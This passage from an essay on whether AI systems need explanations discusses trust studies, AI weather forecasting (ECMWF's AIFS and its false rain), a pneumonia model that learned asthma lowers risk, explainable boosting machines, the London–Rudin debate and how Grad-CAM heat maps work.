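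However, the Center left out what participants did. Papenmeier and colleagues measured how often participants switched to the classifier's label when their own was correct and the classifier's was wrong. With the 97% classifier, they switched 36% of the time when shown faithful highlights, 17% when shown random ones and 6% when shown none. So participants who saw no highlights reported the most trust in this classifier but were the least likely to adopt its errors.

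People who saw no highlights also accepted 26% of the classifier's corrections to their own mistakes, about four times the rate at which they accepted its errors. People who saw faithful highlights accepted 32% of the corrections and 36% of the errors, so the highlights seem to have made people worse at telling good advice from bad. I wouldn't rely much on these figures, because each person had only about one chance to accept an error from the 97% classifier. Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural results ambiguous and want other researchers to validate the measure. The Center should still have mentioned these results, because elsewhere in its letter it calls behaviour "a more objective measure of trust".

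The Center also concluded that false explanations may not easily mislead users of highly accurate systems. But the finding it cites is about the 3% classifier, which people distrusted with or without highlights. For the 97% classifier, people reported the same trust with random highlights as with faithful ones. Highlighting random words is also a weak test of deception because the highlights often look like nonsense. Papenmeier and colleagues left false but believable explanations, like the lender's letter about the late payment, to future research.

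Participants could easily see how accurate the classifiers were, because anyone can judge whether a tweet is offensive and the participants had just done so, but a cancer patient can't judge a surgeon this way. Participants also rated the 3% classifier as much less predictable than the 97% one, although it always gives the opposite answer and reversing its answers would give 97% accuracy. Their trust may have depended largely on how often a classifier agreed with them.

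### Later studies of explanation and trust

Most later research has found that explanations raise reported trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined data from 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), trust scores rose whether the explanation used rules, pictures or ordinary language.

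*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, October 2025) reported a larger effect. Participants reviewed loan applications with advice from two AI systems, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without explanations, 3.51 with a list of important factors, 3.87 with more context and 4.22 when people could question the system. But only 15 people took part, about four in each condition, so one person answering a point higher would have raised a group's average by about a quarter of a point. Sunny describes the results as exploratory.

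Participants in Sunny's study were also more willing to accept the less accurate system when they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it. If that result holds up in a larger sample, it would be concerning, because the explanations did not make the system more accurate.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (November 2026) studied how explanations raise trust by adding text written by a language model to charts about an AI system's decisions. Trust rose by 0.255 points on the study's scale, and 0.239 of that was associated with people feeling they understood the system better. The remaining 0.016 was too small to distinguish from zero. A false explanation can produce that feeling as easily as a true one, as it did for the lender's applicant.

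The tweet study is a poor basis for a general claim that explanations reduce trust in accurate systems, because four coloured words explain very little and people may react differently when they can ask questions. The study does support the claim that people trust accurate systems more when they can see the accuracy for themselves.

### A forecaster that never predicts rain

Being right 9 times in 10 can also be less impressive than it sounds. Suppose it rains on 10 days in 100. A forecaster that always predicts a dry day is right on 90 days but misses all 10 wet ones. Another predicts rain on all 10 wet days and also on 30 dry ones, so it is right on 70 days.

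| | Always predicts dry | Predicts rain on 40 days |
|---|---|---|
| Wet days forecast correctly | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Dry days forecast correctly | 90 of 90 | 60 of 90 |
| All days forecast correctly | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

Which forecaster is more useful depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a farmer can cover her hay for €100 a day and loses €1,000 each day rain falls on it uncovered. If she relies on the "always dry" forecaster, she never covers the hay and loses €10,000 over the 100 days. If she relies on the 70% forecaster, she covers it on 40 days, spends €4,000 and loses no hay. If each wet day cost her only €300, the "always dry" forecaster would be more useful, because she would lose €3,000 instead of spending €4,000. The two are equally useful when a wet day costs €400, four times the price of covering the hay, because it rains on one in four of the days when the 70% forecaster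 predicts rain.

The farmer doesn't need an explanation to work this out, only separate counts for wet and dry days. So the example counts against using a single accuracy figure, and someone who puts accuracy first can accept it. But with an explanation, the farmer would have spotted the useless forecaster sooner. Anyone who learns that its only rule is to predict dry weather can reject it immediately, while someone who knows only the 90% figure has to wait for a wet day.

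### Which patients the AI surgeon fails

The AI researcher Kate Crawford made a similar point in reply to Hinton by asking about the 10% of patients the AI surgeon doesn't cure. If white men were overrepresented in its training data, it might do consistently worse for women and Black patients.

Suppose 80 of 100 patients have typical tumours and 20 have unusual ones. The AI surgeon cures 78 of the first group and 12 of the second, or 90 in all. The human surgeon cures 64 of the first group and 16 of the second, or 80 in all. A patient with an unusual tumour has a 60% chance of being cured by the AI surgeon and an 80% chance with the human, so she should choose the human. If every patient went to the surgeon who does better with their type of tumour, 94 would recover.

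*Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* recommends this kind of matching. It points out that the human figure of 80% is an average over many surgical teams, some of which may do better than the AI. If nobody can break the figures down further, the paper favors the AI surgeon.

About a year after Hinton's question, the computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates observed in *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética* that patients rarely have the figures they would need. Papers seldom report how a system's errors vary with the difficulty of the case, and a manufacturer may keep its training data private. He thought the AI surgeon should probably be legal, subject to strict rules on training data, tests for bias, and warnings, like those on medicines, about which patients should avoid it.

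These demands are mostly for a more detailed record, and the AI surgeon could meet them while remaining a black box. Baeza-Yates also wanted the surgeon to give some explanation, even if it had to make up a story. This seems a mistake, because a patient might choose or refuse an operation based on the story.

### How AI weather models work and how forecasters score them

Weather centres now use forecasters like the Center's unexplained one every day, so weather forecasting is a good place to see how much a forecaster's record can establish. A conventional model simulates the atmosphere using physical equations, while an AI model learns patterns from past weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both kinds. *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (Pinnington, 2026) describes its AI model, the AIFS, as a neural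 network that takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. The AIFS then uses each prediction to make the next, extending the forecast over days. ECMWF trained it mainly on a reconstruction of the weather from 1979 to 2022, which combines observations with a physical model.

For a single forecast, the basic measure is the difference between the forecast and what happened. Many centres also run ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that show a range of possible outcomes. A common score for these is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

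CRPS = (average distance between the members and the outcome) − ½ × (average distance between two members)

A lower score is better. Suppose 10 mm of rain falls, and half the members of a large ensemble predicted 0 mm and the other half 10 mm. The members are wrong by 5 mm on average, and two members picked at random differ by 5 mm on average, so the score is 5 − 5/2 = 2.5. A single forecast of 5 mm would score 5. The ensemble scores better because it showed that heavy rain was a real possibility.

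The AIFS entered regular service in February 2025, and an ensemble version followed in July. *Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, reports that both beat ECMWF's physics-based forecasts on most measures, typically with 5% to 15% less error several days ahead. Rain forecasts improved by about 10%, which makes them as accurate as physics-based forecasts issued half a day to a day later. The AIFS also locates tropical cyclones much better, but it tends to underestimate their strength.

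### The false rain

The AIFS did very well at first, but then it began to predict patches of rain far from any real weather system, which Pinnington calls "rain pox". ECMWF had updated the physics-based system that supplies the AIFS with its starting conditions, and the update changed the soil moisture values. Rain makes soil wet, so the two go together in past data, and the AIFS had learned to predict rain from soil moisture in a way that made no physical sense.

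This was a shortcut, a pattern that predicts well for the wrong reason. The model's good record didn't reveal it because the soil values had always followed the usual pattern. Forecasters could see the problem on the map without an explanation of the network, but they had to understand the cause to fix it. ECMWF corrected the starting conditions and retrained the AIFS to give soil moisture less weight, and its scores also improved slightly. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that an earlier change, which built limits based on physics into the network, substantially improved its rain forecasts.

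A smaller problem appeared with the second version of the AIFS, launched on 12 May alongside another update to the physics-based system (ECMWF, 2026). ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that the new ensemble was less skilful than the old one in places, most of all in the Arctic, though it still generally beat the physics-based forecasts of Arctic temperature. ECMWF suspects that the model had too little training data on winter sea ice. Every new version raises the question of how much of the old version's record still applies.

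### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A forecaster can also be excellent on ordinary days and fail in the rare storms that matter most. In 2025 Sun and colleagues removed all strong tropical cyclones (Categories 3 to 5) from the training data of an AI weather model called FourCastNet, then tested it on Category 5 storms, the strongest kind. The model forecast global weather about as accurately as a version trained on all the data, but it could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there, which suggests that it could apply what it had learned from storms elsewhere.

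The global score missed the failure for the same reason that the "always dry" forecaster is right 90% of the time. Cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of the points on a global grid (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*), so even very bad cyclone forecasts barely affect the average.

Rare storm behaviour can be as difficult to forecast as rare strength. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined Pangu-Weather, an AI model, on storms from 2020 to 2024. The model predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on the rare typhoons that turned suddenly.

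The newest results are more favourable to AI. In October 2026 Chalumeau and colleagues compared recent AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on past tropical cyclones. For 41 storms from 2025, an AI model called FGN gave better forecasts of the storm's position about 90% of the time. Another, GenCast, beat the physics-based ensemble on 78% of them. Both AI models had a larger advantage near cyclones than over the whole globe, whereas one would expect a smaller advantage there if they did well only in ordinary weather.

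Both AI models still underestimated peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble's winds were closer to the reference data. An official planning an evacuation might therefore use the AI models for the storm's path and the physics-based ensemble for its strength, much as the cancer patients did better when each went to the right surgeon.

This doesn't overturn the finding of Sun and colleagues, because Chalumeau and colleagues did not remove strong storms from the training data. They also tested the models only on cyclones that occurred, so their results can't show how often the models predict cyclones that never form. Someone deciding whether to evacuate a city would also want to know that.

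### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism is a philosophical theory of when a record like this is enough. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People can reasonably believe what they see, for example, without knowing how vision works. In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations too complex for anyone to check step by step, and called the result computational reliabilism. Durán and Karin Jongsma extended it to medical AI in 2021.

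Computational reliabilism asks for more than a high score. Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence that a system is reliable:

- **Verification and validation:** checks that the program does what its designers intended and that its results match the world.
- **Robustness analysis:** checks that the results hold up when assumptions or conditions change.
- **Past use:** the successes and failures of the system and of similar methods.
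- **Expert knowledge:** the judgement of the people who build the system and use it.

The AIFS had a good record of accuracy when the false rain appeared, but it was not robust to a change in its soil data. A test with altered soil values might have found the fault before it reached a public forecast. None of these checks requires explaining how the network reached a particular forecast, although expert knowledge of physics helped ECMWF recognise that the rain was impossible.

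One objection is that a system has many track records, and it isn't obvious which one counts. The AI surgeon is 90% reliable at operating on tumours and 60% reliable at operating on unusual tumours, and both figures apply to an operation on an unusual tumour. Philosophers call this the generality problem. In practice, a patient should use the figure for the narrowest group that resembles her case and has enough patients to make the figure dependable. But resemblance depends on which features affect the system's output, and if the system is a black box, there may be nobody who knows which features those are. Forecasters, for example, had no obvious reason to check the AIFS's record separately for unusual soil values.

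A system can also have an excellent record at achieving something other than what the patient wants. In *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, a doctor tells Alice, who has advanced cancer, that an algorithm recommends palliative care over chemotherapy but cannot say why. Studies show that its recommendations lead to better outcomes on average than doctors' judgement. But the algorithm is designed to maximise quality-adjusted life years, and Alice wants to live another six months to see her granddaughter's birth. Even if the record is sound, it may not show her which treatment gives her the best chance of living that long. She at least needs to know what the algorithm is designed to maximise, which her doctor could tell her without explaining how it works.

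Other critics say that doctors owe patients more than good outcomes. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) accepts that reliability might be enough if outcomes were all that mattered, as with paracetamol, but objects that treatment is also a relationship between people, in which patients can expect answers to their questions. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that a doctor who can't explain a diagnosis or treatment fails to respect the patient's dignity and autonomy, and may also give less effective care. These are good reasons to want an explanation. A patient might still reasonably give one up for a 10-point better chance of a cure, but nobody else should assume that she would.

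Doctors have their own reason to want explanations. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* raises the worry that they may be liable for a system's mistakes without having reasons for its advice that they could examine or dispute. Opponents reply that doctors already rely on MRI scanners whose workings they can't explain, and that an AI system's advice is only one part of an assessment. The MRI comparison is limited, because a scanner produces an image that a doctor interprets, while the algorithm in Alice's case recommends a treatment.

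### Where a record can be enough

Weather forecasting suits computational reliabilism unusually well. Forecasters learn every day whether they were right, and a forecast of rain has no effect on whether it rains. They also have long records to test against. ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) describes a new reconstruction that will cover more than 75 years of weather. Snell's *TIGGE at 20* (2026) describes an archive that has let researchers compare rival ensemble forecasts from the world's weather centres for two decades. These records are a good reason to rely on the AIFS without an explanation when it forecasts tomorrow's rain in a place with ordinary weather, but a much weaker reason when it forecasts a storm of record strength.

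Many other uses of AI lack these advantages. A surgeon may wait years to learn whether a cancer has returned, and may see too few unusual tumours to compare results. When a hospital allocates scarce treatment, people can disagree about what a correct decision would be, so accuracy can't resolve the disagreement. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that a fair procedure for such decisions requires explanations even if the system is accurate.

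An employer that uses AI to reject job applicants has the same problem as the lender, because it never sees how the rejected applicants would have done the job. The lender can check its refusals only by lending to people it would otherwise refuse, and when it tried this with 100 of them, 70 of the loans went unpaid.

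## A pneumonia model that had learned a dangerous rule

Hospitals have a problem like the lender's, because they never learn how the patients they admit would have fared at home. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University encountered this problem in the 1990s, when they tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which is cheaper than a hospital bed and usually more comfortable. They trained models on hospital records to predict which patients would die. One model contained a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

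Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the model learned the rule because doctors usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than others. The rule was therefore true of the records, but a doctor who relied on it to send asthma patients home would have denied them the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

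### The records and the models

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 US hospitals. About 11% of the patients died. Clinical experts chose 46 facts about each patient, including age, asthma, temperature, blood tests and X-ray findings. The researchers trained eight models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

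The smallest model used nine facts about each patient and ten numbers, while a neural network used all 46 facts and about 600 weights. Yet among the 30% of patients that each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died. The neural network was not clearly more accurate than the other models.

Its reputation as the most accurate model comes more from a second set of records. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, trained 11 models on 1,601 patients and tested them on 686. They scored each model by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who had a bad outcome a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

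The best neural network scored 0.863 and logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum to a probability, scored 0.774. Caruana and colleagues cite this gap as an example of what people give up by choosing a readable model. But a set of readable rules scored 0.851 on the same patients, and the difference from 0.863 could easily be chance. Much of the gap seems to come from a badly fitted logistic regression model, which had scored 0.828 with only 1,200 training patients and did worse with 400 more. Cooper and colleagues suggest that its method of choosing variables may have been at fault.

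*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule learner that found the asthma rule. Another of its rules predicted high risk for anyone with a systolic blood pressure below 60. Doctors could also set how heavily the program weighed each kind of mistake. The most accurate version, at 90%, classed 4,305 of the 4,352 test patients as low risk, of whom 422 died. Another version counted a death in the low-risk group as 30 times as bad as wrongly classing a survivor as high risk. It classed 1,521 patients as low risk, of whom 15 died. This version was right about only 45% of patients, but it was more useful because it met the doctors' target of about 1% deaths in the low-risk group.

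The team decided against using the neural networks on patients because they worried that the networks had learned rules like the asthma rule that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women with pneumonia, like patients with asthma, received especially intensive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending them home. Caruana and colleagues are sure that the networks had learned the asthma rule too, but the researchers knew several ways to repair it. The team chose to go ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. That model had also learned the asthma rule, but anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

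### An accurate prediction that kills patients

A hypothetical example shows how such a rule can pass a test. Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 patients with asthma and pneumonia, all of whom went to intensive care and 100 of whom died. Researchers train a model on half of these records, and it predicts a 5% risk of death for asthma patients. They test it on the other half, in which 50 of 1,000 patients died, so the prediction is exactly right. The hospital then starts treating anyone with a predicted risk below 6% at home, where 20% of the asthma patients die.

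| 1,000 asthma patients | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|
| In the test records, with intensive care | 50 | 50 |
| At home, on the model's advice | 50 | 200 |

Adding records from more hospitals would not expose the error if those hospitals also sent asthma patients to intensive care. The test measures how well the model predicts who dies under the usual care, but the hospital wants to know who would die without that care.

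The researchers understood this risk. Ambrosino and colleagues wrote that a model trained only on hospital patients learns to predict the risk of dying in hospital. Cooper and colleagues stated that they had to assume a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Sending patients home at random would have been the ideal test of this assumption, but they rejected it as unethical. The assumption fails for asthma patients.

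### A readable model made of curves

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 records with a newer kind of readable model. A generalized additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. Their version also includes some pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if she survives, so its expected value E[y] is her probability of dying, p. The function g converts this probability to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The baseline β₀ is the same for every patient. Each fⱼ is a curve that gives the points to add or subtract for one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features.

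Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The age curve in the 2015 model is flat up to 50, climbs steeply from about 66 and levels off near 90, so a straight line can't fit it. The pairs capture effects that depend on two features. For instance, risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest.

To build the curves, the software makes thousands of small corrections, each using a simple decision tree to reduce the remaining error. It repeats this on 100 resampled versions of the data and averages the results. It then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs by how much of the remaining error they account for. The pneumonia model includes ten of these pairs, for 56 terms in all. Researchers now call such models explainable boosting machines (EBMs), and *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable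 wind farm power control* (2026) uses essentially the same formula for wind turbines.

Caruana and colleagues compared the model with logistic regression and with two black boxes, a random forest and boosted trees, each of which combines many decision trees. The second column gives scores for a larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return within 30 days |
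|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Curves and pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The readable model did best on pneumonia and nearly matched boosted trees on the larger problem. But its version for the larger problem had 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to take in. Caruana and colleagues therefore sorted the terms for each patient by how much they added to her risk. For one patient with a 93% predicted risk, the top terms were her 40 hospital stays, including 19 in the past year. Such a list is faithful because the terms add up to the score, though the top six leave out most of the sum.

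### Reading and editing the curves

Suppose an 86-year-old woman arrives with pneumonia and a fever of 41.6 °C. The baseline score is about −2.2, or a 10% risk of death. On the published curves, her age adds about 0.35 and her fever about 1. If nothing else changes her score, it is −0.85, which converts to 1 / (1 + e^0.85), or a 30% risk.

Now suppose she also has asthma, and the model subtracts 0.5 for it (an invented figure). Her score falls to −1.35 and her predicted risk to 21%. A doctor looking at the asthma graph would see that the model treats asthma as lowering the risk, and would know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The doctor could delete the asthma term, which would return the prediction to 30%, or change it to add 0.5, which would raise the prediction to 41%.

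Either edit would probably lower the model's score on the old test records, because the asthma patients in those records survived more often. *Value-oriented policy distillation* proposes a similar procedure, in which engineers first train the most accurate model they can and then let experts remove or add terms, even if this makes the final model less accurate.

Editing the finished model also differs from deleting asthma from the data and retraining. A retrained model could partly infer asthma from other features, such as wheezing, and learn the same pattern through them. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a feature and retraining changes the remaining curves.

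Their model contained two more suspicious terms, which the 1990s team had not recognised as problems. Both chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more intensive care, and wanted someone to investigate before the model was used.

The heart-rate graph showed a different fault. No patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, the range that includes nearly every healthy adult, because the database recorded both normal and missing values as 0. 91% of patients had a 0. If a hospital entered a real pulse of 80, the model would rely on a part of the curve where it had no training data.

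### Curves and causes

The curves faithfully show how the model makes its predictions, but not why patients die. The model predicted lower risk for patients whose blood urea nitrogen, a sign of kidney trouble, had not been measured, probably because doctors skip the test for people who look healthy. Skipping the test would not itself make a patient less likely to die.

The age curve is harder to interpret. Risk jumps slightly at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement and a change of health insurance might explain the first jump, and that the second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. The second jump might also be due to chance, since the error bars are wider at that age. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) is about making such error bars more reliable, which would help a doctor decide whether a jump is real,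 but not whether retirement caused it.

### London's argument for testing

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should not insist on readable models. People expect experts to explain their decisions, and a structural engineer can, because engineers understand the forces on a bridge. But much about disease remains unknown, and doctors often rely on drugs, such as lithium for stabilising mood, without being sure how they work.

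London adds that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons once removed as much tissue as they could from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the cancer from returning, but trials later showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Researchers stopped the trial early because these people had more cancers and more deaths than those who did not take the supplements.

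London therefore wants regulators to treat an AI system somewhat like a drug. They would approve it for a specific use where tests had shown it to be reliable, discourage other uses, and keep checking its results. This is close to computational reliabilism, with more emphasis on the defined use. He thinks that if a black box is more accurate than the alternatives in that use, choosing a simpler model will lead to more deaths.

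On his view, the pneumonia network correctly predicted which patients, including those with asthma, would die under standard care. A hospital could have used it to find patients who needed more than standard care, but using it to decide whom to admit would have been a mistake.

### Whether a trial would have caught the rule

Cooper and colleagues had proposed a suitable trial in 1997, in which randomly chosen doctors would see a model's predictions, others would not, and the researchers would compare their patients' outcomes. Such trials are practical. The 2005 study cites one with 1,743 pneumonia patients in which a model's predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients.

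But a trial could easily have missed the asthma rule. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, of whom 40 have asthma, and the death rates are those in the invented example. If the doctors follow the model and send all 40 home, 8 die instead of 2. Deaths in the whole group rise from 110 to 116, but chance alone often produces a difference of 14 between groups of this size. The researchers would have to compare the asthma patients separately, and even then 8 deaths against 2 would be weak evidence.

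The doctors might also ignore the advice and admit their asthma patients anyway. The model would then appear safe in the trial because the doctors had overruled it, but it would still contain the rule if a hospital later automated the decision.

London's demand for a defined use works better than the trial. Nobody in the original records was treated at home, so nobody had shown that any of the eight models was reliable for deciding which patients could be treated there. London's demand would therefore have ruled out sending patients home based on any model's predictions, readable or not, before any patient was at risk.

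The condition is hard to satisfy. The records in the 2005 study did include patients treated at home. The neural network recommended home treatment for 394 people, and only 5 of them had a bad outcome. But 132 of the 394 had been in hospital, and the researchers had to assume that they would have done just as well at home. Patients who recovered because of hospital care would have counted as evidence that they didn't need it. Cooper and colleagues stated this assumption openly and called their results preliminary.

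### Rudin's argument for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use self-interpretable models for decisions that can seriously harm someone. She especially objects to adding a post-hoc explanation to a black box. In her view, an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. With an explanation that matches only 90% of the time, one person in ten gets a wrong explanation, and nobody can tell who those people are.

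She also denies that readable models have to be less accurate, at least for tables with meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Rudin reports that three short rules about age and past crimes are just as accurate.

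Reading a model can even make it more accurate, because people find faults in the data and fix them. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while correcting the data after reading the results improved it far more. The heart-rate graph is an example of this kind of discovery.

Caruana (2017) made a similar argument in a talk. He said that a model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95, would not be safe to use unless an expert could understand and edit it first.

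### Whether reading the model would have been enough

The 1990s team found the asthma rule by reading a model, with little effort and before the rule hurt anyone. The rule stood out because it contradicted something every doctor knows. The terms for chest pain and chronic lung disease are less obviously wrong, and the team missed them even though its models were readable. Some of those models were also long, with the rule sets in the 1997 study containing between 90 and 427 rules.

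A reader who spots a bad term still has to decide what to put in its place. The records can't show how asthma patients would do at home, so whoever redraws the graph is relying on medical opinion, and London's examples show that this can have bad results. A doctor might also change a term that was already right. An edited model therefore needs a trial as much as a black box does.

For this case, Rudin's advice seems the better starting point. Doctors can remove the errors they recognise in a readable model, so fewer patients in a trial are exposed to them. London is right about what the error was, and following his rule about defined uses would have caught it without anyone reading a model. But people often use a model outside its defined use without noticing, and a graph in which asthma lowers the risk of death is a clear warning that they have.

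London calls a preference for readable models a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer a readable system to a more accurate black box, which gives designers a reason to build readable ones. A more accurate system saves no lives if doctors refuse to use it. Still, London's objection would be strong if readable models were much less accurate.

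### What readability costs in accuracy

On the pneumonia records, the 2015 model lost no accuracy compared with the black-box models in the table. Recent benchmarks cover many more datasets and show less favourable results.

*TabArena* (2025) ranks methods for tabular data with Elo ratings, the system chess players use. With default settings, the EBM scored 1202 and LightGBM, a popular form of boosted trees, scored 1206, which is effectively a tie. When the researchers tuned each method and combined several versions of it, the EBM rose to 1292 and LightGBM to 1532. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 240 points means LightGBM should do better on about four datasets in five.

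Elo ratings depend on how often a method wins, and the margins can be small. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets. The EBM had the highest average AUC, 0.9188, just ahead of LightGBM at 0.9174. But 16 of the datasets were artificial, and the EBM did especially well on those. On the 24 real ones, the averages work out to about 0.908 for the EBM and 0.909 for LightGBM, a difference that would rarely matter to a hospital.

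The newest black boxes have moved further ahead. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes them as large neural networks that developers train in advance on huge numbers of artificial tables. Given a new table with some of the answers filled in, such a network predicts the missing ones without further training. In the leaderboard that *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports, one of these models, EXAONE-Tabular, scored 1747 against 1362 for a tuned LightGBM, so it should beat LightGBM on about nine datasets in ten. The TabPFN-3.5 model ranked higher still. Since the EBM was already behind LightGBM after tuning, its distance from the best black box has probably grown.

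Rudin's claim that there is often no significant difference therefore looks weaker for tables than it did in 2019. She could fairly reply that a benchmark uses fixed data and that nobody can read a model and fix what is wrong during the test. For images, she accepts that deep learning brought major gains but thinks designers can build in some kinds of readability without losing them.

Like the pneumonia test, benchmarks compare predictions with outcomes in past records, so a model that has learned the asthma rule scores higher than the same model after a doctor has deleted the rule. A black box's advantage may come partly from real medical patterns that the curves can't represent and partly from patterns that would disappear as soon as a hospital acted on them.

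Rudin suggests training a black box anyway, to find out how much accuracy is possible. A hospital could do this with its own pneumonia records and then look at the patients for whom the black box and the readable model disagree. If the black box was more accurate mainly on patients who had gone to intensive care, its higher score would be a poor reason to use it to decide which patients to send home.

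## Heat maps on chest X-rays

Researchers could find the asthma rule because the pneumonia records had a column for asthma. A neural network, however, receives an X-ray as a grid of brightness values, none of which means anything by itself.

Developers usually explain these networks with a heat map, or saliency map, which is a copy of the X-ray with bright colours marking the areas that most influenced the output. It is a feature attribution whose features are parts of a picture. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes how a doctor could use the map to see whether the network relies on the same areas as a doctor would or on irrelevant spots. If the network reports pneumonia, a map that highlights a cloudy patch in a lung is reassuring, but if the map highlights lettering in the corner, the doctor should probably ignore the network.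 This check works only if the map is faithful and doctors notice when it looks wrong.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the most common methods. It applies to convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters over an image to detect patterns. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, each a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly one pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM uses this layer because it detects patterns complex enough to matter for the diagnosis and still records where they are.

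The method has five steps:

1. Run the X-ray through the network and take its score for one diagnosis, before the network converts scores to probabilities.
2. For every cell of every feature map, calculate how much the score would change if the number in that cell rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient.
3. Average the gradients over each feature map, which gives that map a single weight.
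4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results together, cell by cell.
5. Replace negative totals with zero, stretch the grid to the size of the X-ray and colour it in.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

and steps 4 and 5 are

Lᶜ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ)

Here yᶜ is the score for diagnosis c, Aᵏᵢⱼ is the number in row i and column j of feature map k, and Z is the number of cells in the map. The weight of feature map k is αₖᶜ, and Lᶜ is the finished heat map. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

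Suppose the grid has four cells. One feature map responds to cloudy tissue, with a 3 in the upper right cell, a 1 in the lower right and zeros elsewhere. Another responds to metal, with a 4 in the upper left, where a technician placed a marker, and zeros elsewhere. If the weights for pneumonia are 0.5 for cloudy tissue and 1 for metal, the heat map has 1.5 in the upper right, 0.5 in the lower right and 4 in the upper left. The marker is the brightest spot, and a doctor who sees this has good reason to distrust the diagnosis.

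Now suppose the weight for metal is −1, because markers like this one come from a hospital where few patients have pneumonia. The upper left total is −4, which Grad-CAM replaces with zero. The marker now lowers the score by more than the cloudy tissue raises it, but the heat map shows only the tissue. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because they are likely to belong to other categories. That makes sense for locating a dog in a photograph that also contains a cat, but in a diagnosis the evidence against a disease can matter as much as the evidence for it.

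The grids are also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the last layer has 14 × 14 cells, and some X-ray networks have only 7 × 7. On an X-ray 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 7 × 7 grid covers 32 × 32 pixels. A bright square shows where something influenced the score, but not whether it was, for example, fluid, the edge of a rib or the grain of the image.

### Scrambling the network

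In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on the network at all. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working backwards, and compared the heat maps before and after. A faithful map should change a great deal, because the randomised network no longer recognises anything.

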